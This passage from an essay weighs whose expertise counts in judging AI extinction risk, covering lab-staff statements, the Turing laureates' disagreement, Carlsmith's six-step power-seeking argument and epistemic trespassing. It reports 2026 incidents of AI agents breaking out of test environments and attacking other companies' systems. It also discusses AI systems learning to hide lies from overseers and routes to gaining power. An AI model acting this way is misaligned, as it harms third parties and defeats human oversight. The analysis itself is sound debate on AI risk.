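Two months earlier, a much larger group of lab staff had signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). When it was published in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, and Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, lists Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among the other companies represented.

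The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They write that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to slow AI development. No company or country wants to do this alone, and the tools for doing it together do not exist, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

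The signatories do not mention extinction, and they do not ask anyone to slow down now, only to make slowing down possible later. Like the Center for AI Safety's declaration, the statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

Comments added by some signatories show how much their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and said that humanity had to coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google began with "if it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and argued for being deliberate about how it enters the world. It would be a mistake to count both as supporters of Hubinger's estimate.

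Still, the statement is good evidence that concern about losing control extends well beyond safety teams and people about to resign. It is weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because many thousands of employees at these companies did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may never have seen it. Signing also took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed.

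### The reasons Hinton and Bengio give

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computer science's Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction.

In a 2024 interview, Bengio said he was losing sleep over the possibility that an AI system would design a deadly virus to wipe out the human race. He thought no other danger came near it in scale, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. How well AI can design such a virus is partly a question for computer scientists, but other specialists would have to judge whether any person or machine could manufacture and spread it, and whether it would kill everyone.

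Hinton's argument concerns how digital systems learn. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, summarised it in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) but finds none of its steps credible. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce the process in silicon. They could then make as many copies of the result as they like and combine what the copies learn, so that knowledge would grow exponentially and lead to superintelligence.

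He is an opponent and may state the argument more crudely than Hinton does, but at least one step is ordinary engineering. Developers already train a single network by running many copies of it on different material and merging the adjustments. People cannot pool their learning this way, since a surgeon cannot copy thirty years of practice into a student's head. The idea about the brain matters less than it seems to, because copying works whether or not the network resembles a brain. The doubtful steps are the claims that pooled learning will keep producing large gains and that a system that knew far more than people would also escape their control.

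Jordan also objects that Hinton has never created a company that offers real services to real people, whereas Bengio at least does practical work on safety. Hinton knows how networks learn, but Jordan thinks the relevant knowledge is how to make a product work reliably. He sees little of that knowledge among young lab staff and says many of them are not really engineers. That last claim does not fit Coxon, whose job was training models.

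### The engineering case for calm

LeCun is the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His evidence includes incidents in 2026 that frightened many other people, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke out of test environments at leading labs and attacked other companies' systems. LeCun says that the agents did exactly what people had asked. He calls the test environments "leaky and horribly designed", and says that many labs do not understand cybersecurity and that better design would have prevented everything that happened.

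Marks describes the same incidents in nearly opposite terms: the agents broke into real companies although no one had asked them to. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the operators set a goal and the agents found that breaking out was a way to reach it. This is a small example of the power-seeking that Carlsmith predicts.

LeCun's remedy is better containment, which should work as long as the people who design a test environment are better at finding its flaws than the system inside it. By definition, they would not be better at this than a superintelligence. So LeCun also needs a reason to think that superintelligence is far off, or that developers will build it without any motive to break out. He has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, which would explain why he sees these incidents as ordinary accidents.

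In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an AI agent as a conventional program running in a loop. The program sends its goal and situation to a language model, gets back a next step, carries it out and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without alarm, and Newport cites an OpenAI review of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work that found no high-severity incidents.

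Newport thinks the agents in the break-outs were unusual. Their operators had given them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, and put few or no limits on which actions the program would carry out. They had also left the agents running unsupervised for long periods, with instructions never to give up. He concludes that companies should stop building this kind of agent, and that doing so would cost them almost no expected revenue.

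He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. This is a testable technical prediction. AI systems' mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 make it harder to argue that the models are so limited, though a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still be poor at much else.

Newport is more worried than LeCun about lesser harms, and compares the companies' behaviour to mounting Gatling guns on a pack of horses and letting them loose in Times Square. Jordan is also scathing, and says that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. The sceptics are therefore saying that the danger is avoidable and that the companies are not avoiding it. Most air crashes are preventable too, and some still happen, so an estimate of existential risk has to include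 the chance that people will fail to take precautions they could have taken.

### Andrew Ng, from mechanism to motive

In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023), who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, responded to the Center for AI Safety's declaration, which Hinton and Bengio had signed. He said he could not see how AI would cause extinction. He accepted that AI brings bias, errors, job losses and concentrated power, but thought its overall effect would be hugely beneficial. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the fear, and compared the alarm to earlier panics about lifts and cars. But he admitted that prominent scientists supported this one, and he promised to keep an open mind and ask people who believed in the risk to explain it.

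If a leading researcher cannot see a mechanism for catastrophe, that is some evidence that there isn't one, and it is stronger evidence if he has looked hard. Surveys only partly support Manning's claim of a quiet majority. Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, but the AI Impacts survey found that about half gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of 10% or more.

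Ng is about as skeptical as he was in 2023, but his argument is now mostly about why people issue warnings. In another letter, published in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he wrote that takeover scenarios were based more on science fiction than on science. He accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers who give their models away, and said that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to interest investors. By August 2026 he was saying that a "handful" of large labs exaggerated the risks to win regulation that would protect their position, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). Even if he is right about their motives, that does not settle whether there is a mechanism by which AI could cause a catastrophe.

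### Fear as marketing

The timing of the September warnings made the charge easy to believe. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Critics argue that calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and that large companies can afford to comply with regulation that would ruin a small one. Jordan suggests that claiming to be saving humanity also gives a company an excuse when it misses its quarterly targets. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected AI leaders who talk about it of "ulterior reasons".

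This theory fits Coxon poorly. He told Mills that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and he left after four. So Jordan's claim that people who resign in this way already have their stock options is wrong about Coxon's stake in Anthropic. But Coxon still owns a stake in OpenAI, which would gain value if his warning made AI companies look powerful and lose value if it led governments to restrain them. Jordan also thinks such people enjoy feeling virtuous and important, which an outsider cannot rule out.

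Hubinger and Marks are harder cases, because they still work for a company that was about to sell shares. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Someone running a careful marketing campaign would probably not have announced that the company had no plan for controlling its future product.

The critics also disagree with one another. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which conflicts with the view that they are a successful sales trick. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026) describes an April thread in which Ng cited a British study of messages against AI. The study found that talk of extinction failed to persuade the public, while warnings about war, jobs, children and the environment worked. If so, labs that wanted to frighten voters into supporting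 regulation chose the wrong message, though they may have been aiming at governments and investors instead.

Other sceptics think that lab staff mean what they say. LeCun says that many of them suffer from "paranoia", which he blames on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has focused heavily on the risks of AI. Newport talked to people with links to the companies and came to believe that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. Forlini notes a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the leading labs had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. A company can employ both deluded people and people who are pretending, though no one person can be both.

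These fears also predate the commercial interest in them. People on LessWrong were discussing their p(doom) in 2009, long before any company had a powerful language model to sell. Commercial interest may explain why companies let staff voice the fears, or even encourage it, but it did not create them. None of this shows that the fears are correct, since people can be sincere and wrong. Coxon's loss of his shares makes it more likely that he believes what he says, but it is very little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

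Those who dismiss the risk have interests too.

| Person | View of extinction risk | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Serious | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares; keeps a stake in OpenAI |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Serious | Work for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Serious | Left Google in 2023 to speak freely |
| Yoshua Bengio | Serious | University professor; works on AI safety |
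| Jensen Huang | None | Runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need |
| Yann LeCun | None worth worrying about | Founded AMI Labs, a competitor with a different approach to AI |
| Andrew Ng | Science fiction | Runs businesses that teach AI skills and invest in AI companies |
| Emil Michael | A "doom loop" | Leads the US military's adoption of AI; in a legal dispute with Anthropic |
| Michael I. Jordan | Science fiction | Works for a public research institute |
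| Cal Newport | Doubts it, but expects other serious harm | No formal connection to Silicon Valley |

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for industry. AMI Labs will do better if customers decide that language models are neither the future nor a threat. Michael helped to lead talks with Anthropic that collapsed when it insisted on extra safeguards for military use of its AI. His department then declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain, and the company sued.

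Hinton and Bengio on one side, and Jordan and Newport on the other, have no obvious commercial or political stake. They disagree as sharply as people with a financial stake do, so money cannot be the main source of the disagreement.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews give more detail about why technically skilled people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profit organisations. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, which is what Coxon meant by "self-improving superintelligence".

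Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the prospect of AI improving itself one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually argued that it would speed up every other danger and that governments and the public would not keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility. But 16 gave technical reasons for doubting that growth would be explosive, such as limits on computing power or data. At least seven of those 16 must have worked outside universities, so academics were not the only doubters.

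Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. A doctoral student, for instance, doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

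Lab researchers and academics each had an explanation for the other group's views. A lab researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the issue than many politicians. A former lab researcher said that people inside labs had watched progress at first hand and remembered that every earlier argument for why it would stop had turned out to be false. Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who mentions an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Some lab researchers accepted that believers are more likely to join labs.

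If researchers who believe AI is dangerous join labs and those who doubt it stay at universities, the two groups would disagree even if nobody learned anything from working in either place. But if lab researchers are right that closeness to the systems changed their minds, their views deserve extra weight. Tracking the same researchers' views before and after they join a lab might separate these explanations, which interviewing people once cannot do.

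The sample also leaned towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. They recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from the programme for AI safety researchers that funded the study. Field devised the categories alone, and the researchers used Anthropic's Claude model to sort people's positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, so some academics may have changed their minds since.

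Field and colleagues did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the divide over automated research may not extend to p(doom). In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate, 5%. But the survey's industry group was much broader than the few leading labs, so its median might not show a difference between those labs and everyone else.

Half of the 20 people who gave Field a clear answer expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do this, lab staff will know more than everyone else for longer, and the public will depend more on testimony it cannot check.

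### When equal credentials support opposite conclusions

Two of the three Turing laureates are worried and one is not. This split is a reason for caution about siding with the majority, because it is more likely if the experts are guessing than if they are reliable. Suppose that each expert independently has the same chance, *q*, of correctly judging whether the danger is serious. The chance of a two-to-one split is then 3*q*(1 − *q*), which is 27% if the experts are 90% reliable and 75% if they are guessing at random.

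When the three experts split, the majority has only a *q* chance of being right, the same as a single expert, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two. Siding with Hinton and Bengio because there are two of them is therefore no better than asking one expert at random. In practice, the three laureates are not independent, having worked together for decades, and three is a tiny sample. But the AI Impacts survey of more than a thousand researchers found answers from 0% to 100%, so the disagreement is not limited to famous people.

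The split gives a layperson who respects all three laureates more reason to doubt a figure of zero than a figure of a few per cent. A person with "zero concerns" must be confident that the colleagues who disagree are wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 10% already allows a 90% chance that things will turn out as LeCun expects. Respect alone is not enough to determine which figure above zero is right.

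Equal credentials also do not mean equal knowledge of every part of the question. The experts agree about much of what happened in 2026, including that agents broke out of test environments and that the environments were badly made. Whether language models can lead to superintelligence is a technical question, and new systems will provide evidence about it. Whether companies will repair their test environments, and give up hazardous agents while their rivals build them, depends on how organisations behave under pressure. Coxon's time inside two of the companies is relevant to that second question, but he learned about it by watching his managers, and an office administrator in the same building might have learned as much.

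## The view that technical skill does not extend to social consequences

Many critics of the September 2026 warnings grant that lab staff know how AI systems work but deny that this knowledge helps anyone predict how companies, governments and armies will respond to such systems. On this view, a Turing Award might add a lot of weight to someone's opinion on whether language models can become superintelligent, but very little to their opinion on whether governments would act in time.

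### What lab staff can testify to

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has studied information technology policy for four decades. In a university news release, he says that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political implications. He thinks they focus on how AI works and are overwhelmed by its success, but are not very good at seeing it in its social and historical context. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology and distracts from it.

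Mueller adds that he had never seen anyone hail a technology as a harbinger of doom before AI. That could mean people are overreacting, or that AI differs from the other technologies he has studied. Outside his field, there is a precedent in the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, some of whom later warned that nuclear weapons could end civilisation. They could not use physics to predict whether governments would start a nuclear war, but they could use it to predict a good deal about the effects of one.

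In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Jacob Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, because he had worked at both. But Marcus sees less reason to believe that staff at these companies have broad expertise about "how the world works". He also defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic or had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

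Marcus's main example is human extinction. Even if a superintelligent system wanted to take over the world and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would go on to kill every human being. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who fears that outcome explain this with any sophistication. He complains that such people imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work.

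This is a good objection to estimates of extinction, such as Hubinger's. Killing everyone is a different task from killing most people, and skill in machine learning helps little in judging how much harder it would be. The objection is weaker against estimates that include disempowerment. Carlsmith lists ways a system could gain power, including hacking, earning or stealing money, hiring or deceiving people, influencing politics and developing weapons. He notes that it might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. He admits that the list is speculative and that a system could seek power without getting it, partly because laboratories and factories take time to build and are hard to hide. But humanity could lose control in some of these ways without anyone being killed.

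Marcus also thinks people who warn of extinction have misjudged the effect of their warnings. He believes a decade of these warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear them. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to invest, such as the companies' growing sales. If he is even partly right, though, the people giving the warnings badly misjudged how society would react.

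Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, told Nature that letters from technology industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The journal's editors agreed that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and regulation. A group that leaves out people who study elections, labour or war may well lack evidence it needs, though their absence doesn't show whether its estimates are too high or too low.

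### From invention to adoption

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the most detailed account of what a purely technical forecast leaves out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects depend on institutions as well as on the technology.

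Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and societies adapt, for instance by coming to expect software tailored to each person. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A capable model may be too unreliable to make a useful product, users need time to learn, and organisations or laws may have to change, which usually requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise it.

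In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against assuming that people use AI because they have access to it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Most doctors in a survey by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. The share who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

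These figures predate the advances of 2026, and adoption may have sped up since. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so mathematical breakthroughs do not refute their view. In 2025, they said the world would look pretty much the same in 2027.

Slow adoption is a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but by itself it has little bearing on the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough and does not even look particularly hard. Although they are the leading advocates of looking beyond the technology, their view of catastrophe depends on this technical judgement.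 A reader has to weigh it against the judgement of people such as Hubinger and Marks, who work on the problem every day and are much less confident.

Their other safety principle is that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so customers, regulators and professional bodies have many chances to intervene. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are a problem for this principle, because they attacked other companies' systems while their developers were still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with a route to the internet already counts as deployment. But then labs make some of the most important deployment decisions internally, where those outside groups have little say.

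### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was right about the direction of the technology. Software for finding disease in medical images improved quickly, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of such tools.

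Hospitals kept hiring radiologists anyway. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Later that year Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in radiology. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

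Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for their conclusions. Faster reading can increase demand for radiologists if doctors respond by ordering more scans. A neural network's score on a set of test images doesn't measure any of this, so a hospital manager might have made a better forecast than Hinton did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humans, made a similar mistake. In 2021 he published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects did not, overall, get even the direction right. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

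Critics rely on only two cases, which they chose because they fit, and these support less than critics sometimes want. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the mental breakdowns that flattering chatbots seem to have encouraged in some users. The widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote. People had underestimated some social effects and overestimated others. This is a reason to distrust any confident forecast of how society will respond to AI, but not a reason to lower an estimate of existential risk rather than raise it.

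### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne (2019) gives a theory of this sort of error in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the competence to do so. His first example is the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

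Ballantyne, a philosopher, defines expertise as having enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it requires evidence or skills from several fields. The extinction of the dinosaurs is one example, because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each hold part of the answer. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question by the same standard.

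Experts who realise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to become less confident, unless they can explain why the gap does not matter. Ballantyne examines three such explanations and thinks they rarely work. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this as a reason to dismiss astrologers, but he warns that people find it easy to write off a field they do not know, and suggests asking its experts first. An AI researcher might dismiss historians and political scientists because no society has ever faced superintelligence, but historians know how governments have reacted to earlier dangers and how long they took.

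Hinton and LeCun both know the technical evidence, and they disagree. If a researcher made the bolder claim that this evidence settles the matter by itself, Ballantyne would ask why the debate is still going on.

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether skills carry over from one task to another, with discouraging results. This counts against perhaps the most common defence of technical experts' judgement on social questions, which is that anyone clever enough to build a language model can also think clearly about politics. Skills did carry over in one experiment, in which schoolboys in Cincinnati fired air guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But the new task was almost the same as the old one, and skills often fail to carry over when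 the tasks differ more. For example, children in Brazil who could do the sums needed to sell peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

People also apply skills to problems they don't suit. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. AI researchers have had great success extending trend lines, and some may use the same method for questions about jobs or governments.

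Ballantyne asks people who judge questions outside their expertise to be less confident, which does not necessarily mean giving a lower probability. Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99.99%, and Huang, who puts it at 0%, would both have to move towards the middle. Someone who says 10% to express that they have very little idea may already be following his advice.

He also allows experts to investigate other fields freely and to make conditional claims. An AI researcher can say that if companies deploy a certain kind of system, no existing method will keep it under control, and leave others to judge whether companies will deploy it. Christiano's statement about losing control of superintelligence has roughly this form, whereas Hubinger's 10% includes a judgement about what companies and governments will do. Ballantyne advises anyone who wants the whole answer never to trespass alone,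 because a colleague from the other field can check whether a conclusion makes sense there.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with practitioners. Collins never worked as a physicist, but after years among scientists who study gravitational waves, he could answer technical questions so well that physicists struggled to tell his answers from a colleague's. In the same way, a sociologist could learn to judge arguments about alignment without training a model, and an AI researcher could learn from diplomats why treaties fail. However, nobody has any practice at containing a superintelligence, so neither of them could learn that from practitioners.

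Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, as long as they know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, reads Ballantyne as telling people to keep to their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That question applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Kak accuses technologists of drawing the boundary to suit themselves, but Mueller also draws one, and his includes professors of public policy.

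### Whose knowledge each step needs

Carlsmith's six-step argument is a convenient place to look for the limits of technical knowledge. His original figures for the steps multiply to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He later raised the total, and *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures. Those figures still show how the steps of the argument combine. The last column of the table gives the total if one step were certain and the others kept their original figures.

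| Step, by 2070 | Original figure | Knowledge it mainly needs | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at key tasks | 65% | AI research, with some economics | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Economics, business and military strategy | 6.4% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 40% | AI research | 12.8% |
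| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | AI research, and how organisations test and deploy products | 7.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | Politics, security and war, and the abilities of the AI systems | 12.8% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | Ethics | 5.4% |

The first and third steps in Carlsmith's version are the most technical. Their probabilities multiply to 26%, and those of the other four multiply to about 20%, so the two kinds of question reduce the risk by similar amounts. An AI researcher who was certain that both technical steps were true, and who accepted Carlsmith's other figures, would put the risk at about 20% but would have no special authority on that number.

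Suppose a historian of regulation thinks people would almost always stop dangerous systems before those systems disempowered humanity, and so cuts the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step from 40% to 4%. The total falls to about 0.5%. An alignment researcher who keeps Carlsmith's fifth step but raises the third from 40% to 90% gets about 12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, although the two agree on four of the six steps and each changed only the one they know most about. If each accepted the other's revision, both would arrive at about 1.2%.

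The fifth step seems to be a question for historians, and Carlsmith does discuss it largely in terms of how people would respond. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He cites some encouraging precedents: accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans. His discouraging precedent is climate change, which governments still have not solved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

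Historians can study how long regulators took to respond to past dangers, but they need technical help to estimate how long regulators would have to respond to AI, because that depends on how fast AI improves. Carlsmith thinks correction could fail in several ways. For example, AI systems could take over more of the work of improving AI, which would leave people less time to learn from early failures.

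An outsider could also misread those failures. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which weaker systems lie, break out of contained environments or get into systems without permission, and the break-outs of 2026 fit this description well. He warns that developers may correct such behaviour without correcting the objective behind it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and more capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice. If reports of break-outs stopped in 2027, a scholar of regulation might conclude that new rules had worked, even if the systems had only become better at hiding. Only people who can examine the systems directly could tell the difference.

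Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated probabilities for the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised this to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the fourth step. He writes in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies, and he calls the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both had read much of the same work on AI risk and neither specializes in how institutions respond to danger.

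The way Carlsmith divides the question may matter as much as the figures. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland suspects that it pushes estimates down because it treats safety as the default and catastrophe as requiring a series of events. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. If that took four successes with an 80% chance each, the chance of getting there would be 41%. Experts on AI and experts on society could use either framing and get very different answers without disagreeing about any fact in their own fields.

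### Sceptics who trespass

Dismissing the risk confidently also requires knowledge from several fields. When Mueller calls AGI an illusion, he is partly making a claim about what computer scientists can build. Marcus criticises others for their ignorance of war, which is not his field either. He also accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, so his assurance that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 depends on both a technical judgement about timing and his low opinion of the extinction scenarios.

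Sceptics have an advantage because the total probability cannot be higher than the probability of any single step. If someone showed that the fifth step had a probability of 4%, Carlsmith's route to catastrophe would have a probability of at most 4%, whatever alignment researchers said about the third step. A high estimate requires every step to be likely, so it needs support from every field. But this limit applies only to Carlsmith's route, and the 4% must be conditional on the first four steps having already happened. A scholar who thinks that institutions would cope with today's AI has not yet considered the situation in the fifth step.

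Experts on society may misjudge that situation because they misjudge the technology, and even computer scientists find its pace hard to predict. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Ten months later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* reported that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The companies may be wrong, and automated research need not lead to runaway improvement. Even if it does, Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to prevent superintelligence, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

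### Past technologies as a guide

Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the history of technology, and some critics doubt that this history applies to AI. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is not clear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

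A more important difference for existential risk is that earlier technologies did not resist correction. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, while a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it. If he is right, the history of industrial accidents will make AI seem easier to control than it is, and wars and organised crime may be better precedents because they involve intelligent opponents. This strengthens Marcus's complaint that people who fear AI pay too little attention to how wars work.

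Imagining an unprecedented technology can also become an excuse for ignoring institutions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. Anyone who supposes that laws, armies and markets will stop mattering once superintelligence arrives has assumed Carlsmith's fifth step without arguing for it.

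An AI system that breaks into computers would not need customers to adopt it, but it would still need electricity, chips and factories, and for now people run most of these. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and weapons to be much easier for an AI system to take over than ones that depend on human workers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will take decades to adapt to AI, a hostile system could seize far less in 2030 than in 2060.

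## The view that specialists in AI risk should carry the most weight

Some people conclude that AI safety researchers' estimates should count the most because these researchers regularly study how a superintelligent system could escape human control. An engineer who trains models or a historian who studies regulation may go years without considering that question. Roman Yampolskiy, who considers doom almost certain, argues that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and that this does not make them experts in AI safety. He compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily cybersecurity experts.

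Developers mostly ask whether a program works when people use it as intended, while security specialists ask what a clever attacker could make it do. Someone can write good software for decades without learning to think like an attacker. But security specialists find out when they are wrong, because attackers break into systems the specialists thought were safe. AI safety researchers can test some of their ideas on today's models, but not on a superintelligence, because none exists.

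### Instrumental convergence

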